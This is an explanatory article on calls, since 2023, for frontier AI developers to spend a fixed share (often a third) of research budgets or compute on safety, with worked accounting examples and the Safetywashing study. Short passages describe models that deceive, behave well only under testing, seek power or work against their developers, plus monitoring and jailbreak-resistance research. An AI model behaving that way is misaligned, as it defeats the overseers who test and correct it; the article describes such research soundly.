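# Calls for AI developers to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety

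## What a fixed safety share asks of an AI developer

A fixed safety share is a set fraction of an AI developer's resources reserved for safety research, meaning work intended to make AI models less likely to cause harm. The resources may be money, staff or compute (the processing capacity of AI chips, usually counted in chip-hours). Since 2023, prominent scientists have asked the leading AI companies for such a share, most often at least a third of their research budgets. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety work.

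These requests go to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. They differ from other developers mainly in how much computing they use. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, had in mind companies whose models took tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. Budgets have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

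### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier developer uses its compute to serve customers, do capability research and do safety research. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research covers training stronger models and testing better methods for building them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of a single developer, Gan (2026) writes the three shares as *x* for capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers, with *x* + *s* + *i* = 1. Raising *s* therefore means lowering *x* or *i*.

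Gan starts by assuming a split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Published estimates of real splits vary by company and year. In the estimates Gan collects, research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026; the rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Gan notes that this estimate relies on best-effort labels.

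A one-third rule could require that a third of research compute, counting capability and safety research together, go to safety. Under Gan's split, if customers keep their 45 units in every hundred, safety research rises from 5 units to about 18, and capability research falls from 50 to about 37. If capability research keeps its 50 units, safety research has to reach 25, because the research total grows with it, and customers drop from 45 to 25. The same percentage can therefore slow down the next model or leave less compute for paying customers, and the company chooses which unless the rule also specifies where the compute comes from.

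A fixed share also provides more compute as the company grows. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent would provide twice as much after half a year. If a developer instead promised a fixed quantity equal to 20 percent of today's compute, at that rate of growth it would be only 5 percent of the total a year later.

Real accounts would need more than three headings. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers publish audited figures for how they use their compute, with separate entries for serving customers, running automated misuse monitors, and idle chips. Their example disclosure shows 64 percent going to capability research, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to misuse monitors, and 4 percent to other research, including safety research, with 7 percent idle. They count any work that makes models more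 capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Other people classify such work differently, which changes the safety share calculated for the same company.

### Why compute is scarce

Compute is the largest operating expense at a frontier developer, whereas software companies have traditionally worried most about hiring. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from Anthropic's IPO prospectus that the company's compute expense was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Anthropic told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and warned that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build AI products of their own, might serve their own needs first.

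A developer has to outbid other users for any AI chips it wants, even though the world as a whole has plenty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, said in a filing that Willison (2026) quoted that it can use its data centres for its own AI or give outside customers access to some of the capacity, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for such access. If SpaceX keeps chips for its own research, whether on capability or on safety, it cannot rent them out at that price.

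A developer can buy more compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Spending about $5 billion on short-term compute took the company from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Most of its compute comes under multi-year contracts signed well in advance. The stock of chips is therefore close to fixed over a few months, and extra compute for one team comes out of another team's allocation.

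Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a public sale of shares, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", a phrase Gan quotes. The company allocates this compute among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chip time used to test a safety method is therefore unavailable for serving customers or training the next model.

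Some exceptions reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. Some chips sit idle as spares or are waiting to be installed. Some hardware suits one job better than another, and Anthropic warns in the same filing that it could end up with leased equipment that doesn't suit its needs. One workload can also serve two purposes, as when a developer trains on its customers' conversations or when a safety technique makes a model more useful.

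Researchers need so many chips because they find out which ideas work by trying them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46 percent, doubling compute alone raises it by about 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it. The formula describes capability research, and safety research may not follow the same exponents. Even so, a safety team that hires people without getting chips for their experiments will gain less than its headcount suggests.

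AI systems, which run on chips, have also begun to do some of the labour of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and describes how AI systems are speeding up that work. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its research compute in the same July week for which it estimated its safety share. As that figure rises, part of a developer's budget for researchers becomes spending on compute.

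### What safety research consists of

"Safety research" covers a mixed set of activities. Delaney and colleagues sorted the work into eleven approaches, which fall roughly into four groups.

Several approaches change how a model learns or what it can do. Research on human feedback aims to improve ways of training models on people's judgements, including when people struggle to judge the answer. Unlearning deliberately makes a model worse at selected dangerous tasks. Safety by design is the attempt to build systems that are safe by construction, such as through formal proofs that they will behave in certain ways.

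Other researchers study a model's internal reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability translates the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. Work on honest AI aims to make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately.

Much of the field is testing. Safety evaluations check whether a model has dangerous abilities before its developer releases it or trains it further. Robustness research improves a model's worst behaviour on strange inputs. Researchers who study power-seeking examine whether models try to gain influence or resources, and how to stop them. Researchers also build "model organisms", models they deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can try out safety methods on a known case.

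Finally, some work takes the model's faults as given. Control research looks for ways to limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developer, and multi-agent safety deals with the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

One experiment shows why safety research can require many chips. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and nobody can test that situation directly. Delaney and colleagues describe a substitute that Collin Burns and colleagues tried in 2023, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a much stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers compare it with a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels to see how much ability was lost through poor supervision. Each comparison takes at least two training runs of the strong model, and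 researchers must repeat it with many pairs of models and many tasks to find a trend. The test is also most informative when the strong model is among the best available, which is the model customers are paying to use.

Other safety work needs far less computing power. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, which makes interpretability suitable for universities. A compute share therefore suits some kinds of safety research better than others. A team short of good ideas or experienced people could also receive a third of the chips and have little worth running on them.

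### Shares, results and procedures

Outsiders can ask a developer to commit a share of its resources, achieve a result or follow a procedure. A promise to put a fixed share of money, compute or staff into safety is a *spending pledge*. A promise to achieve a result, such as never deploying a model above a stated level of risk, is an *outcome commitment*. A procedure is a step the company must take regardless of what the step reveals, such as letting outside experts examine its risk assessment.

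A developer can easily meet a requirement on safety spending, risk or audits without meeting the others. It could spend a third of its compute on safety and still release a dangerous model because the research failed or managers ignored it. Another developer could stay below a risk threshold while spending very little on safety, if its models were too weak to do much damage. A company could also fail every audit despite completing them all on schedule.

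They also have to be checked in different ways. To verify a share, an auditor needs records of what the chips were used for and a rule for deciding which of that work counts as safety. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as one of three public measures of what a developer is doing, and the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

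Verifying a result is harder, because someone has to measure the danger itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. There was still room for doubt even though the threshold was in writing and METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data.

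The METR review is a procedure, and it is easy to check whether it took place. Much of what governments have obtained from developers consists of similar procedures. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models, with internal teams to make sure the controls work, independent auditors to assess them and a board committee to oversee the results. As Gan observes, the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

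### Who makes the promise

A company's executives divide up its budget under the board's supervision, so the people who would have to honour a safety share also answer for revenue and for the next model. Anthropic's unusual structure is meant to give other aims some weight. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

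That purpose does not specify how much money or compute should go to safety research, so management decides the amount. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down developing its models unless the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, it would be hard to get one company to commit alone to a safety share large enough to delay its next model, even a company that advertises its concern for safety.

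Most promises about safety spending are voluntary. A developer writes its own terms, and usually no court or regulator can enforce them. Whether giving a fixed share of resources to safety research would make AI safer depends on what the extra research would find and what the developer would give up to do it. Whether the developer would keep its promise if chips ran short or a rival pulled ahead is a separate question. A sound rule can fail because companies abandon it. A company can also keep to the letter of its promise without making its models any safer, by relabelling existing work as safety research.

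## The calls for one third

The idea of a fixed share began as a call to balance AI development with work on safety. In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, left Google so he could talk openly about the technology's dangers. In a tweet of 5 May, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he said that people should carry on building AI but also put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe".

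In June he repeated the phrase at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. According to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, he thought the government "could maybe encourage" the big developers to put comparable resources into understanding how AI might try to take control. He described the field as 99 very smart people trying to make AI better and one trying to work out how to stop it from taking over.

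The same month, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recommended in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI labs put a substantial part of their staff and budgets into safety research, "say, at least 30 percent of research scientists". They meant this as a rough figure and expected that it might have to rise as AI became more powerful. They pointed out that researchers were publishing about fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every one on safety.

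Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal made the argument to the US Senate on 25 July. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In his spoken statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he asked for resources to protect the future "at least as much as we are collectively globally investing" in AI capabilities. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) compared the investment he wanted to the space programme and nuclear technology but gave no ratio.

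Bengio's spoken standard, parity between safety and capability research, applied to the whole world's spending. Governments could have met it by paying for all the extra safety research, even if no company changed its spending. It was also more demanding than a third, because parity gives safety half the total if all AI research is either capability or safety work.

### The paper of October 2023

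Three months later, Bengio and Hinton asked for less, but from particular organisations. On 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. Time counted 24 authors. They included a third Turing Award winner (Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing), the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

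The phrase "ethical use" and the paper's list of research problems both make the request broader than Hinton's earlier appeals, which were about AI taking control. Some of the problems concern the reliability of the models: supervising systems that can produce false but convincing answers, keeping their behaviour predictable in new situations, and understanding how they reach decisions. The list also covers "inclusive AI development", meaning methods that reduce bias and reflect the values of the many groups AI will affect.

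Bengio and colleagues also wanted better ways to find dangerous abilities, to detect models that behave well only during testing, and to estimate risk in society at large. They wanted tools against AI-assisted influence campaigns, biological threats and cyberattacks as well. A company could therefore spend its third on bias and cyber defence and do very little about loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues suggested that public funders offer research grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

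The research share was one of many demands. Carrier Management (2023) reported it alongside a call for governments to make companies legally liable for foreseeable and preventable harms from their frontier systems. Bengio and colleagues also wanted regulators to require registration of frontier systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Governments would prepare to license the most capable future systems and, if necessary, halt work on them. Until such rules existed, Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments stating which safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability.

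These rules depend on the research. Bengio and colleagues explained that existing tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A regulator who asks for proof of safety needs better tests than now exist, and the safety share would help pay for them. The researchers conceded that nobody knew whether technical work would solve the main problems in time. If it didn't, they wrote, only "extreme governance measures" would stop competing companies from cutting corners.

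The paper uses firmer language about disclosure than about spending. It says regulators "should mandate" incident reports and the other disclosures, but it only calls on companies to allocate a third of their research budgets to safety. It does not propose a law requiring them to do so.

### Why a third

To argue for more spending on safety, Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about it, close to the 2 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. They argued that training bigger models on more chips had solved many capability problems but would not solve safety problems. They also argued that few people had worked on many of the safety questions, so extra effort had a fair chance of producing results, and that preparing too early would do far less harm than preparing too late.

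All of this would support a quarter or a half just as well. The paper also did not include an estimate of what companies were spending on safety at the time. Safety's share of publications is a poor substitute, because a company may publish little of its capability research, and one paper can cost a thousand times as much as another. Readers therefore could not tell whether a third would mean doubling a company's safety budget or multiplying it by twenty.

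The paper's only remark about the size of the figure is that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Whether that is true depends on what else the budget contains. If a company spends $900 million on AI research and divides it between safety and capabilities alone, a third gives safety $300 million and leaves $600 million for capabilities. The two are equal only if another $300 million goes to something else, such as adapting finished models for particular products, and the paper doesn't describe any such division. "Comparable" probably meant "of the same order of magnitude", and a third looks like a round number that several very different people could agree on.

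The paper's intended readers may also have influenced the choice of a simple fraction. Bengio told Time that the paper was meant to help policymakers, the media and the general public. A fraction is easier for them to remember than a research agenda. The one-third call worked as a slogan, and Carrier Management's report opened with it. No calculation supports one third as an estimate of how much safety research the world needs.

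### The Oxford statement

A second group made almost the same request a week later. Scientists from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had met earlier in October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio and Yao convened it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the group's statement in English and Chinese on 31 October, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

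The statement has 19 signatories, six of whom had also signed the paper of 24 October, so it is weak evidence of independent agreement on one third. Hinton did not sign the statement. FAR AI, a non-profit partner in the meeting, lists him in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* as a signatory of the later statements from Beijing and Venice.

In the English text, the signatories asked the leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of a third of their AI R&D to AI safety. They asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The Chinese text is slightly more exact, since developers would commit at least a third of their R&D funds to AI safety *research*, while the English could also cover running safety filters or monitoring users.

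The Chinese signatories included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Their support matters because a developer that fears foreign rivals has less to lose from spending a fixed share on safety if those rivals agree to do the same. But the signatories were mostly academics, and they couldn't commit the leading companies to anything.

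As in the October paper, the spending request was weaker than the others. The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of ability, independent audits, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed "red lines", but they asked companies to commit the safety spending voluntarily.

### Comparing the wordings

The journal *Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the October paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), on 20 May 2024. By then the paper had 25 authors. The University of Oxford (2024) announced it with comments from several of them, shortly before the next AI summit, in Seoul. The publisher of *Science* also issued a press release, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*.

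| Text | Who should pay | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, October 2023 | Major tech companies and public funders | At least a third of their AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |
| Oxford statement, English | Leading AI developers | A minimum commitment of a third of their AI R&D | AI safety |
| Oxford statement, Chinese | Leading AI developers | At least a third of their AI R&D funds | AI safety research |
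| *Science* version, May 2024 | Major tech companies and public funders | At least a third of their AI R&D budget | The research problems listed in the paper, plus AI safety and ethical use |
| *Science* publisher's press release | Major technology companies and public funders | At least a third of their budgets | Assessing and mitigating risks |

The *Science* version ties the money to the paper's list of research problems, which an auditor could use as a starting point. But it keeps "ensuring AI safety and ethical use" as a further purpose, so work that isn't on the list could still count.

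The press release leaves out "AI R&D", and a third of a company's whole budget is much more than a third of its AI R&D budget. In the previous section's illustrative split, where 45 of every 100 units of compute serve customers, a third of research compute is about 18 units and a third of all compute is 33. News reports also changed who the proposal was aimed at. VentureBeat listed the October proposal as a demand on "companies and governments", which would include firms that train no large models.

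None of the texts defines AI R&D. It might or might not include the final training run of a model the company is about to sell, or the cost of building a data centre. The texts set no threshold for "major" or "leading". They also give no start date or period for measuring the share, and they name nobody to check it. The Oxford signatories didn't state what total the governments' "same proportion" refers to. It could be all public money for AI research, or only the part that goes to universities and non-profits.

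One document also calls for companies to "allocate" a third, which means spending it, while the other calls for a "commitment", which a company could make today and keep years later. Both set a third as a minimum, so a company that already spent more would have no reason to cut back.

### Hinton turns to compute

In 2024 Hinton began to express the share in terms of computing resources. BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), published on 14 June, reported his view that companies should spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources on studying how a more intelligent AI might escape human control. In his view, no company was spending close to that share. He estimated a 50 percent chance that such an AI would arrive within twenty years, and argued for running many experiments before it did.

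By April 2025 he had returned to a third, telling CBS News that AI companies should give "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. When CBS asked the labs for their actual figures, none supplied one. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) covered the interview for *Fortune* on 28 April.

Hinton's fractions sound like the one in the October paper, but a developer would have to give up more to meet them because, taken literally, they apply to all of its computing, including the chips that serve customers. In the same illustrative split, where capability research starts with 50 units and safety with 5, giving safety 20 units leaves capability research with 35 if customers lose nothing. Giving safety a third of all computing leaves capability research with about 22, less than half of what it had. His 2024 figure also has a narrower purpose than the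 paper's, since work on bias or influence campaigns would not obviously count as research on keeping control of AI.

Hinton said "like a third", and ten months earlier he gave a range of 20 to 30 percent, which suggests that he had a rough size in mind. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. That is far below all of these figures, so at least for Anthropic, any of them would mean an increase. The exact figure matters more to someone drafting a rule, and some 2026 proposals set it at 25 percent.

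### Early objections

Much of the early public criticism was about the worry behind the request, existential risk. At Collision in June 2023, Hinton mentioned an editorial that *Nature* had just published, which by his account argued that fear-mongering about existential risk distracts people from the actual risks of AI. Bengio and colleagues answered this kind of objection in their paper, writing that present and future harms often have similar causes, so investment in safety would help with both. Putting bias and ethical use on the list also gave people who worried about present harms a claim on the money. This compromise means that less of the third has to go to the catastrophic risks that were the paper's main subject.

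LeCun disagreed with his fellow prizewinners about the danger of AI, and if he is right, a third of research budgets is far too much to spend on safety. When an interviewer at Collision raised LeCun's view that the good effects of AI would overcome the bad, Hinton replied that he doubted whether a good AI could get the upper hand over a bad one.

Critics of regulation often say that it stifles innovation. Russell told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 that "there is no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. This is a fair point about products, but it doesn't settle how to divide a research budget, since safety experiments still compete with capability research for chips.

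Hendrycks and colleagues, who favoured a large share, identified a problem with any figure. Developers commonly train their models to satisfy users' preferences, which makes the models less likely to produce toxic language, a standard measure of safety. But users also prefer cleverer assistants, so the same training improves the models' reasoning and coding, and therefore their capacity to do harm. A company could count all of that work towards its third and end up with a more dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted safety research to improve safety *relative to* general capabilities, and wanted developers to measure both before claiming that a technique had reduced the risk. The calls of October 2023 do not include such a test.

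## What the fraction measures

A safety share is the amount a developer puts into safety research divided by a stated total. If *S* is the compute used for safety research and *C* is the compute used for capability research, the safety share of research compute is *S* / (*S* + *C*). The safety share of all compute is *S* divided by all the compute the developer uses, including what it uses to serve customers. Either share can rise because the developer does more safety research, does less of the other work included in the total, or classifies more of its work as safety research.

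### Money, compute or staff

A hypothetical developer employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and 200 of them work on safety. It also spends $9 billion a year on research compute, 6 percent of which goes to safety projects. Its safety share is 20 percent by staff, 6 percent by compute, and 7.4 percent by money ($740 million out of $10 billion). The share by money is close to the share by compute because the company spends nine times as much on compute as on researchers.

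The unit can matter more than the fraction. This developer is two thirds of the way to the 30 percent of research scientists that Hendrycks and colleagues asked for. It is less than a third of the way to 20 percent of computing resources, the low end of the 20 to 30 percent that Hinton asked for in 2024.

Compute is also harder to add up than staff, because an hour on a new chip provides more computation than an hour on an old one. Suppose the safety team gets 100 hours on old chips while capability researchers get 200 hours on chips twice as fast. Safety then has a third of the hours but a fifth of the computation. Larsen and Dean propose that developers convert all compute into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion rates.

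The fraction also depends on the period measured. A developer that measures its share between large training runs will report a higher figure than one that measures during a run. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate covered a single week, and Larsen and Dean suggest a report every two weeks. These figures cover compute used over a period, whereas OpenAI's 2023 promise concerned the compute it had secured by then.

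If safety's share is measured against all of a developer's compute, it can fall without any cut to safety research. A developer that doubles its chips and uses all the new ones to serve customers halves its safety share, even though its safety researchers have as many chips as before. Measuring against research compute avoids this, but someone then has to decide where research ends and product development begins.

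### One company, several safety shares

Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure shows how much these choices matter. It divides 100 units of compute into 64 for capability research, 4 for other research, 4 for misuse classifiers, 19 for serving customers, 2 for serving customers in conversations that the developer then uses for training, and 7 that sit idle. The "other research" category covers research with minimal effect on capability and can stand in for safety research for now.

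In a second published version of the disclosure, the company has deliberately slowed down. It allocates 19 units to capability research, 11 to other research, 11 to classifiers and 51 to customers.

| Counted as safety | Total | Original company | After slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 of 100 (4%) | 11 of 100 (11%) |
| Other research | All compute except idle chips | 4 of 93 (4.3%) | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
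| Other research | Research compute | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Other research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 8 of 72 (11.1%) | 22 of 41 (53.7%) |

To give safety a third of its research compute, the original company would need 22.7 units for safety research. Safety now gets 4, so the company would have to move nearly 19 units out of capability research, cutting that compute by 29 percent. If it wanted to keep all 64 units of capability research, it would need 32 units for safety, or 28 more than it has now. Serving customers and idle chips together account for 28 units, so without buying more chips, the company would have to stop serving customers and put all its idle chips to work on safety.

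Counting the classifiers makes the target easier to reach. A third of 72 is 24, and the company already has 8, so it would have to move 16 units. The company could also argue that final training runs are product development and leave them out of the total. If those runs took 30 of the 64 capability units, this would raise its safety share from 5.9 to 10.5 percent, even without counting the classifiers or moving any chips to safety work.

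After slowing down, the company spends more than a third of its research compute on safety, yet safety research has gained only 7 units. Most of the rise in safety's share comes from cutting capability research from 64 units to 19. This result would please someone who wants AI development to slow down more than someone who wants much more safety research.

### Which work counts

Safety spending is harder to define than the total research budget, because safety researchers disagree about what belongs to their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a project is safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as well as on catastrophes. They observe that many researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat safety as a branch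 of engineering. They consider these restrictions arbitrary and think people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

Defining safety research by its aim makes sense for an academic field, but it would be a weak accounting rule because a company can easily state a good aim. Larsen and Dean's rule is based on effects on capability, which makes it harder to abuse, but it leaves out a lot of useful safety work. If 6 of the 64 capability units in their example served both safety and capability, the broader, aim-based definition would give a safety share of 14.7 percent of research compute, compared with 5.9 percent under their rule.

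A third approach is to ask whether the company would have done the work anyway. If it would, counting the work towards a pledge adds nothing to safety. The three approaches often give different results.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the standard method for doing so. People write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare several of the model's own answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first trains on those predictions. The researchers presented this as alignment, meaning work to make AI do what people intend. Training the largest version this way took about 1.6 percent as much computing as the original training of GPT-3, the model they started from. They concluded that spending more on alignment was a more cost-effective way to serve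 their customers than training larger models.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) treats the same training as a capability improvement. Human judges preferred a small model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, a gain equivalent to using over 130 times as much training compute. But the models improved little or not at all on standard language tests. The training made them much more useful but not much more knowledgeable, so whether it counts as capability research depends on how capability is defined.

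Of the 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues reviewed, 31 were about improving human feedback, the largest category. Excluding them all as product development would cut the count by 39 percent. But the category also includes work that is hard to dismiss that way, namely research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, such as Burns's experiment with weak and strong models.

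Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal reasoning, made up another 24 percent of those papers and easily fits most definitions of safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that knowing how a model reaches its answers makes its behaviour easier to predict and steer. A company could also use that knowledge to find out why a model fails at coding, and the project would then count as capability research under Larsen and Dean's rule.

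**Misuse filters.** Anthropic uses separate classifiers to screen what users ask its Claude models and what Claude answers. According to figures collected in *Exstill* (2026), an early version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent but added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later reduced the extra cost to roughly 1 percent. For the company in the example, the same reduction would lower the compute used for filters from about 4.5 units to 0.2. If filters count as safety, the company's safety share would drop from 11.7 to 6.2 percent because its filters had become more efficient.

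The cost of a filter depends partly on how it is estimated. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers based their estimate on the amount of text each classifier would read and write, and assumed for simplicity that the classifiers checked whole answers. Inventing a better filter is research, unlike running one.

**Monitoring live systems.** OpenAI monitors its Astra model for signs of misalignment whenever outside customers have it use tools, and *Exstill* notes that the company described the compute cost as significant. This cost grows with the number of customers. It also has no obvious place in Larsen and Dean's disclosure, whose classifier heading covers misuse by people but not misbehaviour by the model.

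**Security.** Protecting a model from theft reduces harm by keeping it from people who would misuse it. It also protects the company's most valuable property, so the company has a strong reason to pay for it anyway. Delaney and colleagues left security out of their review because they were studying how to build safe models, though they agreed that it could reduce risk. Security takes many engineers and relatively few chips, so counting it as safety work would change safety's share of money or staff more than its share of compute.

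A developer legally required to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model will run those tests with or without a safety pledge. A new testing law raises the company's safety share if the tests count as safety research, but if only voluntary tests count, it lowers the share of any company that was already running them. The results may also help capability researchers, since a test of whether a model can automate AI research measures an ability that the company is trying to improve.

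### Capability spillover and relabelling

Much of the difficulty comes from capability spillover, the gain in model ability that safety work produces as a side effect. Nobody has a reliable measure of it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which also published Larsen and Dean's proposal, considers a rule under which companies use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as putting another 5 percent of compute into capability research, which would double the effective amount of capability research.

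At the same rate, one unit of safety research advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. When the company in the worked example moves its 18.7 units to safety, its effective capability research falls by about 15 units. Most of the slowdown would remain, but the rate is a guess, and it would be much higher for instruction training than for, for example, work on detecting deception.

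Spillover from safety research into capabilities can be useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns of an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that might put companies off using a safety technique. If a method makes models both safer and better, companies will adopt it without pressure, so they don't need a pledge to make them pay for it.

A company could also relabel existing work as safety work without changing what it does. The example company could reach one third of research compute by relabelling 18.7 of its 64 capability units. This temptation isn't limited to AI, and firms in China have relabelled ordinary expenses as research to qualify for tax breaks.

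The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety and capability, and that a regulator will know far less about it than the company does. A manager who has to meet a spending target can count every doubtful project as safety research and believe each decision is right, so inflating the fraction doesn't require much dishonesty.

### The "Safetywashing" study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments about what counts as safety with measurements. In *Safetywashing*, they asked whether the standard tests of AI safety measure anything different from general ability. If a model can score better on a "safety" test simply by being bigger, a company can advertise a capability improvement as safety progress, which they called safetywashing.

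The researchers collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models (models further trained for conversation) on 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Among the chat models, this score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation across the 12 tests.

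Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, where a higher result always meant a safer model, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the same order, zero would mean no relationship, and minus 100 percent would mean the reverse order. They treated anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

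| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
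| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

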